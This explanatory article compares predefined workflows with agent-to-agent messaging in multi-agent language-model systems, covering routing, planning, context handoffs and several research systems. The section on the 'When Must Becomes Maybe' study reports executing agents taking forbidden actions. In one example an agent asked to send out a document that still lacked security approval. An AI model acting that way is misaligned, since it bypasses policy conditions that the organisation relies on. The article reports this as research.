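# Workflows and agent-to-agent messaging in multi-agent language-model systems: coordination, task completion and cost

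## Two ways to coordinate several language-model agents

A multi-agent language-model system divides a task among several language models, or several copies of the same model, each with its own instructions and tools. One might search the web, another read documents and a third write and run code. The system needs some way to determine which model acts next and what text it receives. In a workflow, engineers write the rules for this before the task starts. They can instead leave the rules to the models, which then send one another messages during the task. The choice between these methods affects how often the system completes its tasks and how much text the operator pays for it to process.

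### Agents, tokens and context

A language model alone takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with instructions and tools. The model chooses each action based on what it has read so far. *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) represents an agent simply as a = (m, r, t), where m is the model, r is the reasoning pattern or prompting strategy, and t is the set of external tools. Two agents can therefore share a model and differ only in their instructions or tools.

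The model cannot open a web page or run code itself, so it produces a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs. The surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads on its next turn. In one case from *Beyond Rule-Based Workflows* (Ren, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a web agent had to find the names and birth dates of every winner of the American television show *Survivor* through August 2023. Such an agent would typically request a search, read the results, request one of the pages, and continue until it produced an answer instead of another tool call.

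Developers measure all this text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and model providers bill for both input and output tokens. A model's context is everything it reads in one call, and the context window is the maximum length of that text. Contexts grow quickly in long tasks. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) explains that tool results, the model's own reasoning and user messages accumulate until the agent reaches the limit or the user is paying for text that no longer helps.

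An agent can use only what its model learned in training and the text in its context. The model keeps no memory between calls, so a program must supply that text again for each call. Likewise, if a web agent has spent twenty turns looking for birth dates, another agent can't use any of that work until something copies it into that agent's context.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains in its guide for programmers that a subagent (an agent that another agent starts for part of a job) normally begins with a fresh context. The programmer can pass it content from the parent only through the text of the prompt, which therefore has to include any file paths, error messages or decisions that the subagent needs. The exception is a "fork", which starts from a copy of the current conversation. Anthropic also notes that intermediate tool calls and results stay inside the subagent,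 and only its final message returns to the parent. If two websites gave different birth dates for the same person and the subagent left that out of its final message, the parent would have no sign that the date was in doubt.

### Who picks the next step, and who composes the next context

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, gives a compact description of how a multi-agent system runs. The system consists of a set of agents, a graph of the channels between them, and a protocol that picks the first agent, routes to later ones and determines when to stop. A shared history h starts out as the task itself. At step t the active agent reads h and produces an output y, and the program appends it:

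h ← h ⊕ y

The protocol then picks the next agent from the history, the current agent and the graph, and the loop repeats.

Two parts of this loop can vary. A line of code or a model's output may determine the routing. The next agent's context may come from a common history of every output, or from a message that another agent writes to it.

In the guide to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building multi-agent systems, Microsoft recommends that the developer, rather than the model, decide what happens next when the process has rules of its own. A document-review pipeline, for example, must always go through drafting, review, revision and approval in that order. The model is better suited to choosing the next step in open-ended tasks, where the right path depends on what the agents find. Microsoft places most real applications between these two cases, with code controlling the overall process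 and agents handling the steps that need judgement.

How to compose the next agent's context is a separate choice. With context concatenation, a program joins earlier outputs according to a fixed rule, such as "put the web agent's answer underneath the next subtask". This takes no extra model call and does not distort the text. But the program ignores the content, so it passes on a list with half the birth dates missing just as it would a complete one. An agent that writes a message can select from the earlier results, point out gaps and ask for something specific. However, writing the message takes a model call, and the agent may leave out something the recipient needs.

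In a strict workflow, engineers define the task states, the order of steps and the rules for passing results in advance. In an agent-to-agent system, agents decide at run time whom to message and what to say. Papers tend to present these as the only two options, but a system can combine them, for example by fixing who messages whom in advance and letting the agents decide what to say.

| | A program joins earlier outputs | Agents write messages |
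|---|---|---|
| **Code written beforehand picks the next step** | Sequential pipeline | Debate with a fixed number of rounds |
| **A model picks the next step at run time** | Puppeteer | CORAL's system |

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, ran both designs in the top row on prediction-market questions. Their pipeline has three stages, such as research, analysis and forecasting, and each stage works from the previous stage's output. In their debate, three agents read one another's outputs and revise their own, and the code stops them after two rounds. Debate is a border case because the agents respond to what their peers write, but a program delivers the outputs on a fixed schedule and no agent chooses a recipient.

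Puppeteer, the system that Dang and colleagues built, sits in the opposite corner. A central model, the "puppeteer", picks one agent at each step according to

aₜ ~ π(Sₜ, τ)

Here τ is the task, Sₜ is the system's state at step t (the agents' states and the information gathered so far), and π is a policy that assigns each agent a probability of acting next. The chosen agent receives its part of the state and produces an output, and the system updates the state with that output before the next step. The run ends when the policy selects an agent that terminates it or when the resources run out. Dang and colleagues started from a variant of the Llama 3.1 model and trained the policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rises with the quality of the answer and falls with the computation used.

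So a model does the routing in Puppeteer, choosing an agent afresh at every step but not giving it instructions. Ren and colleagues describe the chosen agent's context as a concatenation of previous outputs and argue that this limits the system's robustness. They base this argument on Puppeteer's design and did not run the system in their experiments. Their argument does identify the right difference between the two cells in the bottom row.

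### OWL and CORAL's system

The running examples are OWL, a workflow system for general tasks that Mengkang Hu and colleagues published in 2025, and CORAL's agent-to-agent system, by Ren and colleagues. Ren and colleagues compared the two on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants. The systems tied when every agent ran on a strong model, and CORAL's system led by 8.49 percentage points when the workers ran on a weaker one.

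The description of OWL below comes from the CORAL paper, which presents a competing system. Six of its eight authors list an affiliation with Coral Protocol, the organisation behind the CORAL toolkit, and they have an interest in making OWL look rigid.

Ren and colleagues describe OWL as having a planner, a coordinator and three workers. The planner splits the task into subtasks, and the coordinator assigns each one to a worker. The web agent searches and browses, the document agent handles files, images, audio and video, and the reasoning and coding agent writes and runs programs. The system then follows state rules written in advance. If a subtask counts as a success, the system moves on to the next. If it fails, the system splits the whole task again, which is called replanning. OWL's public code allows two replanning attempts by default, but Ren and colleagues raised the limit to three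 to match the original paper.

They call this kind of design a rule-based decision tree. The label fits the state rules, but OWL's planner and coordinator are language models. While the system runs, models make choices such as creating a subtask about *Survivor* winners and deciding that birth dates are a job for the web agent. The engineers fixed the short list of states a subtask can be in and the consequence of each. OWL therefore belongs near the top left of the table but not in its corner, and in the middle of Microsoft's spectrum.

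CORAL's system keeps the planner and the same three workers, whose tools come from OWL's public code. It replaces the coordinator with an "information flow orchestrator", an agent that decides what happens next and instructs the others. The orchestrator can exchange messages with the other agents and submit the final answer, but it cannot search, read files or run code. Its instructions are to monitor the task, question other agents when something is uncertain, relay subtasks along with the earlier results they depend on, and confirm the answer with the planner or another suitable agent before submitting it. The planner can only exchange messages, and it works when the orchestrator consults it.

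Engineers also fixed much of CORAL's system in advance, including the five roles, the prompts, and a 30-minute limit, after which the orchestrator must submit its best answer so far. The system doesn't completely separate messaging from concatenation either. In the paper's equations, a worker's reply depends on the accumulated message history as well as its own prompt and tool results, which implies that some earlier text reaches the worker verbatim. The main difference from OWL is that a model reads each worker's result and decides what to do next, whereas OWL uses a rule.

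"Agent-to-agent" may also suggest that everyone talks to everyone. In CORAL's system they do not. Ren and colleagues impose a condition on every message from agent i to agent j:

i = o or j = o

where o is the orchestrator. The planner cannot message the web agent, and the web agent cannot ask the coding agent for help. This arrangement is a star, in which every message passes through one agent. In a mesh, any agent may message any other.

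The difference grows quickly with the number of agents. A star of n agents has n − 1 pairs that can communicate, and a mesh has n(n − 1)/2. Five agents, as in CORAL, have four pairs in a star and ten in a mesh, while fifty agents have 49 and 1,225. Dang and colleagues remark in a footnote that mesh systems with 50 agents can take up to ten hours to produce a few hundred lines of software. They offer the figure as motivation and do not test it, but one would expect such delays if many of those pairs are in use. The star's weakness is that all results go through the orchestrator's context, so that context fills up fastest, and an error that the orchestrator makes or overlooks can reach every worker.

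Surveys use slightly different words for the same structures. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes centralised, distributed and hybrid orchestration, and uses "routing" only for directing a task or message to a particular agent. CORAL's system and Puppeteer are both centralised in those terms, though they pass on information differently.

### Seven elements of a coordination scheme

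Routing and context do not exhaust what a designer has to settle. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov list seven elements that together specify how agents interact, whatever models or software a developer uses:

1. Endpoints: which agents exist, and what form of input and output each one has.
2. Topology: which agents may send messages to which others, as in a star or a mesh.
3. Authority: who has the last word on routing, on accepting an intermediate result and on the final answer. This can be one agent or a procedure such as a vote.
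4. Synchronisation: whether agents act when a message arrives, all at once in rounds, or independently with no common clock.
5. Aggregation: how several outputs become one, for instance by averaging forecasts or by letting an orchestrator choose.
6. Termination: what ends the run, such as a maximum number of rounds, sufficient agreement, or an exhausted budget.
7. Failure handling: what follows a timeout, a malformed reply or a disagreement that will not go away. The system might retry, fall back on a default, carry on without the agent in question, or abort.

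They observe that the last of these is typically implicit and improvised. They also point out that systems with the same topology can differ in authority. Two systems may have identical channels, but an orchestrator has the final say in one, while the agents in the other criticise one another as equals.

The list is useful for interpreting comparisons. OWL and CORAL's system have nearly the same endpoints but differ in at least authority and failure handling. Either or both could explain a difference in their scores, and the label "workflow" or "agent-to-agent" doesn't identify which.

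### Origins

The idea of independent units that coordinate by messages is much older than language models. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov trace it to the actor model, which Carl Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 1973. An actor is a unit of computation that hides its internal workings and reacts only to the messages it receives. Language-model agents fit that description, but the same input can produce different outputs, a message in ordinary language has no guaranteed format, and its meaning can drift over several exchanges without an obvious error at any step. The first widely used frameworks for such agents date from 2023 and took different approaches. *Holos* (2026) describes AutoGen as a general-purpose way to program conversations among agents, and MetaGPT as an assembly line for complex tasks such as software engineering, modelled on the standard operating procedures of human organisations.

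### The Agent2Agent protocol

Ren and colleagues use "A2A" for agent-to-agent communication in general, which in their system runs through CORAL's own toolkit. They do not mean Agent2Agent, a technical standard usually abbreviated the same way. That standard addresses how an agent from one company can find and use an agent from another without custom code for every pairing.

*Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a client, which may be another agent or an ordinary application, communicates with a remote agent. The remote agent publishes an "Agent Card", a machine-readable file that lists its skills, address and login methods. The client fetches the card and sends a message. The remote agent either replies directly or opens a task with an identifier and a defined state, such as working, completed, failed, or waiting for more input. The client sees the results, but not the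 remote agent's reasoning, memory or tools. A separate standard, the Model Context Protocol, covers how an agent connects to its tools and databases.

Google released Agent2Agent in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 became final on March 12, 2026, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*. On August 17, the project moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation and also hosts the Model Context Protocol. Rijo reports that by November 2026 the stable version was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate. According to the project's announcement, A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), more than 150 organisations back the protocol, and the cloud services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built-in support for it. These figures measure adoption and are not evidence that agents complete more tasks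 when they choose their own messages.

The Agent2Agent standard is neutral between the two designs. A fixed workflow can use it to call a remote agent at the same step of every run, and agents that message each other freely inside one program may not need it. Microsoft's framework also lets a developer wrap an entire workflow as a single agent. Agent2Agent clients can call that agent over the web without any indication that a predetermined sequence of steps is producing the replies.

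## Planning the task and routing its parts

Before any worker can start on a task like the *Survivor* question, the system must decide how to divide the task and which agent gets each part. OWL makes both decisions for every task, in a fixed order. CORAL's orchestrator can choose not to divide the task.

### Planning in OWL and in CORAL's system

Ren and colleagues draw OWL as a decision tree. The planner splits the task and the coordinator picks a worker, which returns a result and marks its subtask as done or failed. OWL then moves on or replans according to a fixed rule based on that label.

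In the *Survivor* case, the web agent found every winner but not all of their birth dates, and it marked the subtask as done. OWL went on to the later subtasks with an incomplete list and gave a wrong answer. OWL followed the rule correctly, but the label was wrong. The web agent had no good label to choose because the tree has no branch for a partly finished subtask.

In CORAL's system, the orchestrator is the first agent to read the user's question. Its prompt has no rule for when to split a task, so the model has to decide. Ren and colleagues found two planning patterns in their logs.

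They call the simpler one direct dispatch. One GAIA question is a sentence written with all its letters in reverse order, which asks for the opposite of the word "left". The orchestrator sent the whole puzzle to the reasoning and coding agent without involving the planner, and noted that the task was simple. That agent reversed the text and replied "right". In OWL, as Ren and colleagues describe it, even this puzzle would go through the planner first.

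The other pattern is planner-mediated decomposition, which is closer to what OWL does. For a question about a paper on AI regulation, the orchestrator asked the planner to split the task, and the planner returned a list that began with a search for papers from June 2022. The planner is instructed not to name agents or tools in the subtasks, only to try to make each subtask achievable by one agent. The orchestrator then picks the agent. The orchestrator can also report a problem to the planner and ask for a new plan, as it did when the web agent could not find an archived page about a Ben & Jerry's ice cream flavour. Alternatively, it can keep the plan and reword the instruction or try another worker.

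Ren and colleagues argue that direct dispatch makes success more likely and saves tokens. This is plausible, and needless splitting did harm results on PlanCraft, a planning benchmark. However, they give examples of each pattern but do not count how often the orchestrator chose it or how often that choice was right. On GAIA's easiest questions, where direct dispatch would be expected to help most, OWL scored higher when every agent ran on the strong model.

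### Four ways to choose the next agent

In Microsoft's Agent Framework, an edge is a connection that carries messages from one step of a workflow to another. Microsoft's *Edges* lists several types, including direct edges, which send every message to the same next step regardless of its content, fan-out edges, which send messages to several steps at once, and fan-in edges, which bring several results together. The engineer has to know the order of the steps beforehand, and a direct edge fails when a task does not suit that order. For example, a document that needs a tax specialist will never reach one if the pipeline contains only a writer and an editor. This failure recurs with every such document, so its cause is fairly easy to find.

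A rule or classifier can route messages, using conditional edges that test each message before it moves on. In an example from Microsoft, messages with a priority below normal go to one step, remaining messages below high go to a second, and everything else goes to a default. The engineer has to know the categories, the right recipient for each, and a message feature that identifies its category.

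Surface flags are often a router's weak point. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared routers on 26 tasks, each calling for one of four actions: use a tool directly, run code, split the task, or just reason. The flags matched the task's purpose in 16 tasks. In the other ten, they were missing or misleading, although the written description was clear.

| Router | Flags match (16) | Flags missing or misleading (10) | All 26 |
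|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same route | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Keyword and flag rules | 100% | 0% | 62% |
| Text similarity | 88% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The text-similarity router got all ten hard cases right without a language model, by comparing the words of the description with a sample text for each route. So the rules failed because they relied on the flags. Chen and colleagues designed those ten cases to defeat flag matching and labelled the answers themselves, so the 0% score doesn't show how often rules fail in ordinary use. The test was also too easy to show where a model would fail. As they point out, a misrouted task still produces a plausible answer, and an operator may not notice the error.

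A model can choose at each step which agent gets the next part of the task. CORAL's orchestrator does this, as does OWL's coordinator within the limits of the tree. With this method, engineers don't need to define categories, but the model needs an accurate description of what each agent can do.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested what happens when the agents describe themselves. Three agents bid to review a contract, and a router picked one. A clause about where data may be stored violated a company policy that only the legal reviewer could consult. The router passed over the legal reviewer in 149 of 240 runs and usually chose a generalist instead. The legal reviewer scored 84.1% on the clause and the generalist 35.4%, with half marks for partial detection.

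The wrong choice was hard to spot afterwards. In 123 runs, the executive summary kept a risk warning but left out who had reviewed the contract and what qualified them. Later steps limited the damage, and only six runs both lost the warning and got past the approval stage. Ma and colleagues suggest routing tasks by independently tested ability instead of the agents' own claims.

A message addressed to the right agent may still not arrive if other agents have to pass it on. *CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026) isolated this problem by giving each of 25 agents an encrypted message and telling it which other agent held the decoder. Agents could write only to their neighbours, which had to forward the message and return the decoded text. When all the agents were linked through one hub and used a fixed message format, five of the eleven models completed every exchange in the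 minimum of 96 model calls. None did so in a chain, where a message may have to pass through many agents. The model gpt-oss-20b failed to act on requests equal to 23% of its message total, and almost no agent got its message decoded. GLM-5.2 had a problem that success rates alone would not reveal. It succeeded for 91% of the agents but made twice the minimum number of calls, and 45% of its messages were duplicates.

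**Publish and subscribe.** Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a message bus, a shared channel where agents publish events under named topics instead of addressing one another. Other agents subscribe to the topics they need, and a router delivers the matching events. In Anthropic's example, a triage agent classifies security alerts, then network alerts go to one investigator and alerts about stolen credentials to another. A new kind of investigator can subscribe without anyone changing the existing agents.

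The engineers have to choose the topics and make sure that the agents use them consistently. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) loosens this requirement with a broker that selects recipients for each message based on its content. The broker can score how close the message is in meaning to what each agent handles, or a language model can choose the recipients.

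Anthropic warns that if the router misclassifies or drops an event, the system "fails silently, handling nothing ...". An orchestrator that has assigned a subtask expects a reply, so a missing one is a sign of trouble. But on a bus, the publisher usually expects none, so an alert about a stolen password could disappear without producing an error message or a wrong answer.

Some of these failures can be found by checking how the agents are connected. The dashboard in *Wactorz* (2026), a system in which agents communicate only through topics, flags three problems: a topic that no agent reads, a subscriber whose topic has no source, and an agent that expects a data field that the topic does not carry. These checks would miss an alert sent to the wrong topic if that topic had readers. Catching that error requires tracking individual events, for example with an alarm for any alert that has produced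 no finding after ten minutes.

### Can a workflow cover every case?

Ren and colleagues argue that engineers cannot list every state of a complex task in advance, and that workflows therefore struggle with unforeseen cases. This holds for distinctions that nobody encoded. In OWL, the choice between moving on and replanning depends on a worker's result x only through its label:

next step = r(ℓ(x)), where ℓ(x) is "done" or "failed"

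Two results with the same label lead to the same kind of next step. A complete list of *Survivor* winners and a list with missing birth dates were both labeled "done", so no rule r could have treated them differently. Engineers could add a "partly done" label, but other unexpected results might require more labels.

Still, a workflow can respond to a case without having a special rule for it. A default branch accepts every message that matches nothing else and can send it to a person or a general-purpose agent. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026) proposes a version of this. An agent first looks for a tested workflow that fits the user's request. If there is none, it can work out the steps as it goes, while the store develops a workflow for later requests. The first user therefore gets a less robust process than later users, who get the tested workflow.

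A default branch would not have helped with the *Survivor* list, because the result matched "done" and never counted as unusual. A model-driven check could have helped. Engineers could place a checking agent after every subtask, give it the original request and the result, and let the result through only if the agent finds it complete. They would have to foresee that some results will be incomplete, but not think of birth dates specifically. The check could still miss the gap, as could CORAL's orchestrator. Microsoft explicitly supports this mixture, letting the developer choose whether a model, ordinary code or a person makes the decision at each step. Ren and colleagues compared their system with one workflow that has coarse states, so their comparison is weaker evidence against a workflow with such a check.

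A workflow can also be created after the task is given. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, developed a language for specifying which agent sends what to whom. Their method turns the overall specification into a separate program for each agent and guarantees that the agents will not deadlock (all end up waiting for one another). In an extension, a language model writes the specification at run time and the same guarantee applies. The guarantee covers only the structure of the exchange, so the content of a message can still be wrong.

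Developers can measure how well a particular workflow handles user requests that break the planned order of a conversation. The tests in *FlowAgent* (2025) insert such requests and score both the agent's immediate response and its performance over the whole session. The usual tests of workflow agents check mainly whether the agent follows the procedure, so an agent could pass them and still be unable to respond properly when a user asks for step four before step two.

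### Designs between a fixed workflow and free messaging

In several research systems, a model designs the workflow. *MasRouter* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describe models trained to set up the collaboration after reading the task but before any agent starts work. Puppeteer (Dang and colleagues) chooses agents one at a time as the work proceeds. *AGENTCO-OP* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) assembles a workflow for the task and changes any parts that fail.

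| System | Fixed before the task arrives | Chosen for the task before work starts | Left to run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MasRouter | Menus of collaboration modes, roles and models | Mode, number of agents, role and model of each | No routing decisions |
| Conductor | Set of workers, limit of five steps | Subtasks, worker for each, earlier results each one reads | None in the basic version; a new workflow in the recursive version |
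| Puppeteer | Agents and their prompts, limit on steps | Nothing | Next agent, when to stop |
| AgentCo-op | Library of skills and tools, repair policies | Roles, order of steps, format of handoffs | Repairs to the parts that fail |

**MasRouter** picks from menus of six collaboration modes, 26 roles and four language models. The modes include debate, a chain of agents, and methods that need only one agent. A small network reads the query and first picks a mode. It then sets the number of agents:

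k = ⌈δ · γ⌉

where δ is the network's estimate of the query's complexity, from 0 to 1, and γ is the maximum number of agents, which Yue and colleagues set to six. A query with δ = 0.4 gets three agents. The network assigns the roles one after another, taking the earlier ones into account so that a tester can follow a programmer, and finally gives each agent a model. Training rewards correct answers and penalises cost.

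Yue and colleagues then replaced each choice with a random one to measure its effect. On the MATH benchmark, the full system scored 75.42%. Accuracy fell to 73.01% with random roles, 72.77% with a random collaboration mode and 71.08% with random models. Picking a suitable model therefore mattered more than picking the form of collaboration, at least on these problems. Leaving the cost penalty out of training hardly changed accuracy, at 75.18%, but raised the cost from $3.58 to $5.07. MasRouter cannot react once the agents are running, so if the first agent misreads the question, the others carry on with the roles they have.

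**Conductor** is a language model with 7 billion parameters that directs much larger ones. It writes the whole plan as three lists: the instructions for each step, the worker assigned to it, and the earlier results that worker may read. For a programming problem about arrays, its plan assigned one model to develop an algorithm and another to implement "the algorithm described by the previous agent" in Python, with access to the first model's answer. A program then runs the steps in order and copies the permitted results into each worker's context. Conductor therefore uses context concatenation, with a model choosing what to include.

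Writing explicit natural-language instructions for agents is a central part of what Conductor does, so Ren and colleagues are incorrect to list it among the systems that give none. Their other criticism, that the routing is complete before execution, applies only to the basic version. In the recursive version, Conductor reads its earlier plan and the last worker's response, then either returns the answer or writes a new workflow.

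During training, Conductor received a reward of 0 for a plan that the program could not parse, 0.5 for a valid plan with a wrong answer and 1 for a correct answer. Nielsen and colleagues report that it averaged 77.27% on seven benchmarks, compared with 74.78% for GPT-5, its best worker. Its plans averaged about three steps, with more for hard programming problems than for multiple-choice questions. Recursion, which let Conductor plan again after seeing its first results, raised the score on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench from 37.8% to 40.0%. GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly on that benchmark, and Conductor moved work to Claude and Gemini models in its second plans. It could not detect the problem without the first results, which suggests that even a well-trained planner benefits from seeing the results of its plan.

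**Puppeteer** can use new results after every step. Dang and colleagues gave its agents different habits of work, such as critique, summarising or splitting the problem. The policy learned when to call each one from this reward:

R_T = r − λC_T at the last step, and R_t = γR_{t+1} − λC_t before it

Here r is the quality of the final answer, C_t is the cost of step t, λ sets how much cost matters, and γ (here a discount factor) makes later rewards count slightly less. The cost term grows with the number of steps, so another round of critique is worthwhile only if it is likely to improve the answer enough to outweigh the added cost. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) poses a more general problem of the same kind, in which an orchestrator may call up to K workers, each at a cost, and can stop at any point and accept the score for the outputs it has.

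With a pool of large models, training raised Puppeteer's average score from 0.6893 to 0.7731. With small models the gain was slight, from 0.6273 to 0.6324. The policy also learned to save tokens. It ended runs earlier when the agents were strong, and when they were weak it kept runs about as long but chose agents that used fewer tokens. Given the incomplete *Survivor* list, Puppeteer could call a critic but could not tell it to look for missing birth dates, because the policy selects agents and writes no messages.

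**AgentCo-op** searches a library for skills, tools and existing agents that suit the task, then connects them in a graph and specifies the format of the output each part passes to the next. In one genomics task, it combined two agents that other developers had built separately. The first agent found 53 genes that were more active in a particular group of heart cells. A broker checked the list and converted it to the required format, and the second agent interpreted the genes.

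While the workflow runs, a reviewer monitors the outputs, tool errors and costs. If something fails, AgentCo-op changes only the agents, tools or connections involved. It stops when the result passes validation or it reaches the repair limit. It discards the changes after each task, so a repair for one unusual question does not affect the next.

Shen and colleagues report an average of 80.6 on six benchmarks, against 74.3 for AFlow, which searches for one good workflow per benchmark, with the same small model used throughout. The comparison needs some caution because their paper lists AFlow's score on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA as 71.4 in one table and 20.0 in another. They also acknowledge that local repair can fix a broken step in a poorly organised workflow and still miss a better way to organise the whole task.

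## Delegating work and passing on what is known

Once the system has picked a worker, it has to give the worker text to read. Whether a program or another agent assembles that text, it may leave out something the worker needs or include a lot of unnecessary material.

### One subtask written out both ways

Suppose the user in the *Survivor* case wants to know which winners were born in May. The web agent has returned its list with some birth dates missing, and the next subtask goes to the reasoning and coding agent. The two texts below are invented for illustration.

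With context concatenation, engineers write a template before any task arrives, and a program fills in the gaps:

> Overall task: (the user's question, word for word)
>
> Completed subtask: Find every U.S. *Survivor* winner up to August 2023 and their birth dates.
>
> Result: (the web agent's whole answer, with every name, the dates it found, "unknown" for the others, and its notes on the websites it tried)
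>
> Your subtask: List the winners with a birthday in May.

The rule behind this template is

x = p ⊕ q ⊕ y₁ ⊕ … ⊕ yₖ ⊕ s

where x is the worker's context, p its standing instructions, q the user's question, y₁ to yₖ the earlier results, s the new subtask, and ⊕ means "followed by". Engineers can also choose a narrower rule, such as passing on only the latest result.

An orchestrator might send this instead, with the list underneath:

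> Here are the *Survivor* winners and the birth dates that the web agent found. It found no date for the three I have marked. Please list the winners born in May, and tell me whether any of those three could change the answer.

The template gives the worker the web agent's exact words, including each "unknown", along with notes on websites that the worker doesn't need. It doesn't highlight the missing dates. In the message, the orchestrator points them out and asks for something useful in response. But this means the worker depends on the orchestrator to notice the missing dates and copy the others correctly.

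### How CORAL's agents exchange messages

Ren and colleagues give every agent two tools for communication. The first sends a text c from agent i to agent j:

send_messages(aᵢ, aⱼ, c)

The second makes an agent wait for a message m that is addressed to it:

wait_for_mention(aᵢ) → m

The wait is blocking, so the agent does nothing else until a message arrives. Sending does not block, so an orchestrator could in principle write to two workers before waiting for either. The equations include the 30-minute limit on the whole run but no time limit on a single wait.

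Every message has the orchestrator at one end, so the run consists of the orchestrator's messages and the replies to them. The orchestrator's next message is

m₍ₒ,ₜ₎ ← fₒ(H, q, pₒ)

Here fₒ is the orchestrator's model, H is the history of messages between the orchestrator and the other agents, q is the user's question, and pₒ is the prompt that describes the orchestrator's role. The message contains either a question or an instruction, and the system adds it to H. Agent j then replies:

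m₍ⱼ,ₜ₎ ← fⱼ(z̃₍ⱼ,ₜ₎, H, pⱼ)

where z̃ is whatever the agent's tools returned, if it used any. The reply also goes into H. The orchestrator can then write another message or submit the final answer:

submit ← fₒ(H, q, pₒ)

The model receives the same inputs as it does for a message, so it decides when to stop by interpreting the history and the submission criteria in its prompt.

The user's question q does not appear in the worker's formula, so a worker receives the question only if the orchestrator includes it in a message. The tool results z̃ appear only in the worker's formula. If the web agent opens thirty pages, none of them enters H, so the orchestrator has to evaluate the work from the agent's reply.

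In one logged exchange, the web agent had to find out when someone added the label "Regression" to an issue (a public report of a bug or request) in the GitHub repository of NumPy, a numerical software library. It replied that it could not find the exact date or the user responsible, and the system added this reply to H. The orchestrator then told the reasoning and coding agent that the web agent had failed to get the date from the issue's page, and asked for Python code to fetch the issue's timeline through GitHub's programming interface. The coding agent ran the code, which produced z̃, and reported what the timeline contained.

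Although a template could have forwarded the web agent's report of its failure word for word, it could not have suggested the timeline. That suggestion came from a model that had read the report and had information that another agent could run code.

The equations do not specify how much of the history H each worker reads. The orchestrator had to tell the coding agent about the web agent's failure if each worker sees only its own messages, but not if each worker reads all of H, because the coding agent would then have already read about it.

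*RobotUse* (2026), which describes a system for controlling robots, has a more explicit version of the same arrangement. The main agent hands over a subgoal g, its constraints and the relevant context, and a subagent works on it in a separate context h. The main agent's history then grows by only two items:

Hᵢ₊₁ = Hᵢ ⊕ (gᵢ, ρ(h⁽ⁱ⁾))

where ρ(h) is the subagent's report. This has to include the outcome, the reason for it, the current camera image and any unresolved issues. The subagent returns when it has reached the subgoal, or when its progress so far gives a reason to reconsider the subgoal or its constraints. A list of required contents like this reduces the chance that a report leaves out the very thing the main agent needs.

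### What gets lost in a composed message

In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) measured one kind of omission directly. They asked models to build business agents, such as one that checks contracts against company policy. An orchestrator gathered the requirements and delegated the programming to a coding agent, which saw only the orchestrator's written instructions. The orchestrator's prompt specified that attached documents would arrive in a field named "file_data". In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator did not pass on this name, so the coding agent had to guess it.

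In one contract-review build, the orchestrator wrote that the document text was "whatever is in the input", without naming the field that held it. The coding agent's program looked in three other fields and never found the contract. Contract-review builds with this omission scored 0.18 on average, and the rest scored 0.44.

Stronger models mostly avoided the problem. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never dropped the field name in 18 relevant builds each, while GPT-OSS-120B dropped it in 8 of 18. Srivastava and colleagues chose to measure the field name because a script could search for it. They could not count lost business rules or partly reported answers from the client this way, so the 9.9% rate covers only the field name, not omissions in general.

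They propose giving the coding agent the specification as a file. This uses concatenation for the part where exact wording matters and a composed message for the rest. *MarkovSim* (2026), a system for engineering simulations, goes further and allows handoffs only through documents with a fixed structure. The planning agent turns a problem specification into a simulation plan, and the execution agent works from the plan alone. Neither sees the other's working messages. A human engineer approves both documents, which matters because the execution agent cannot recover a requirement that the plan omits.

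A message can also mention a requirement without making clear that it is binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied office tasks with an unmet condition, such as sending out a document that the security team must approve first. A reviewing agent correctly identified the condition, a model then wrote a handoff, and an executing agent chose an action without access to the company's policy. In one case the handoff described the missing approval as a formality to complete afterwards. The executing agent acknowledged that approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

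When the handoff stated the condition in its original form, the executing agent never chose a forbidden action. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of handoffs had lost or weakened the condition, and the agent chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Sun and colleagues designed the handoffs to make the condition hard to preserve and told the executing agent to treat them as authoritative. In a separate comparison, even a light summary weakened 25% of the conditions, but this led to no forbidden actions.

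Here too, the repair was to copy the important information into the handoff. Sun and colleagues added four fields to a set of damaged handoffs: an instruction to stop, the unmet condition, who can resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. The share of runs in which the executing agent recognised the condition rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. The instruction to stop had the largest effect, since the other three fields without it produced recognition in only 40.6% of runs.

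### How many reports fit in one context

If copying is so reliable, a system might simply copy everything. The context window limits how far this can go. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, state the limit for a star in which N workers each send one report of m tokens to a central agent with a window of W tokens:

Nm ≤ W

The central agent can read at most 100 reports of 2,000 tokens each if its window holds 200,000 tokens. In practice the limit is lower, because its instructions and tool descriptions use up part of the window. Longer reports generally preserve more information, but fewer of them fit, so the designer has to trade detail from each worker against the number of workers.

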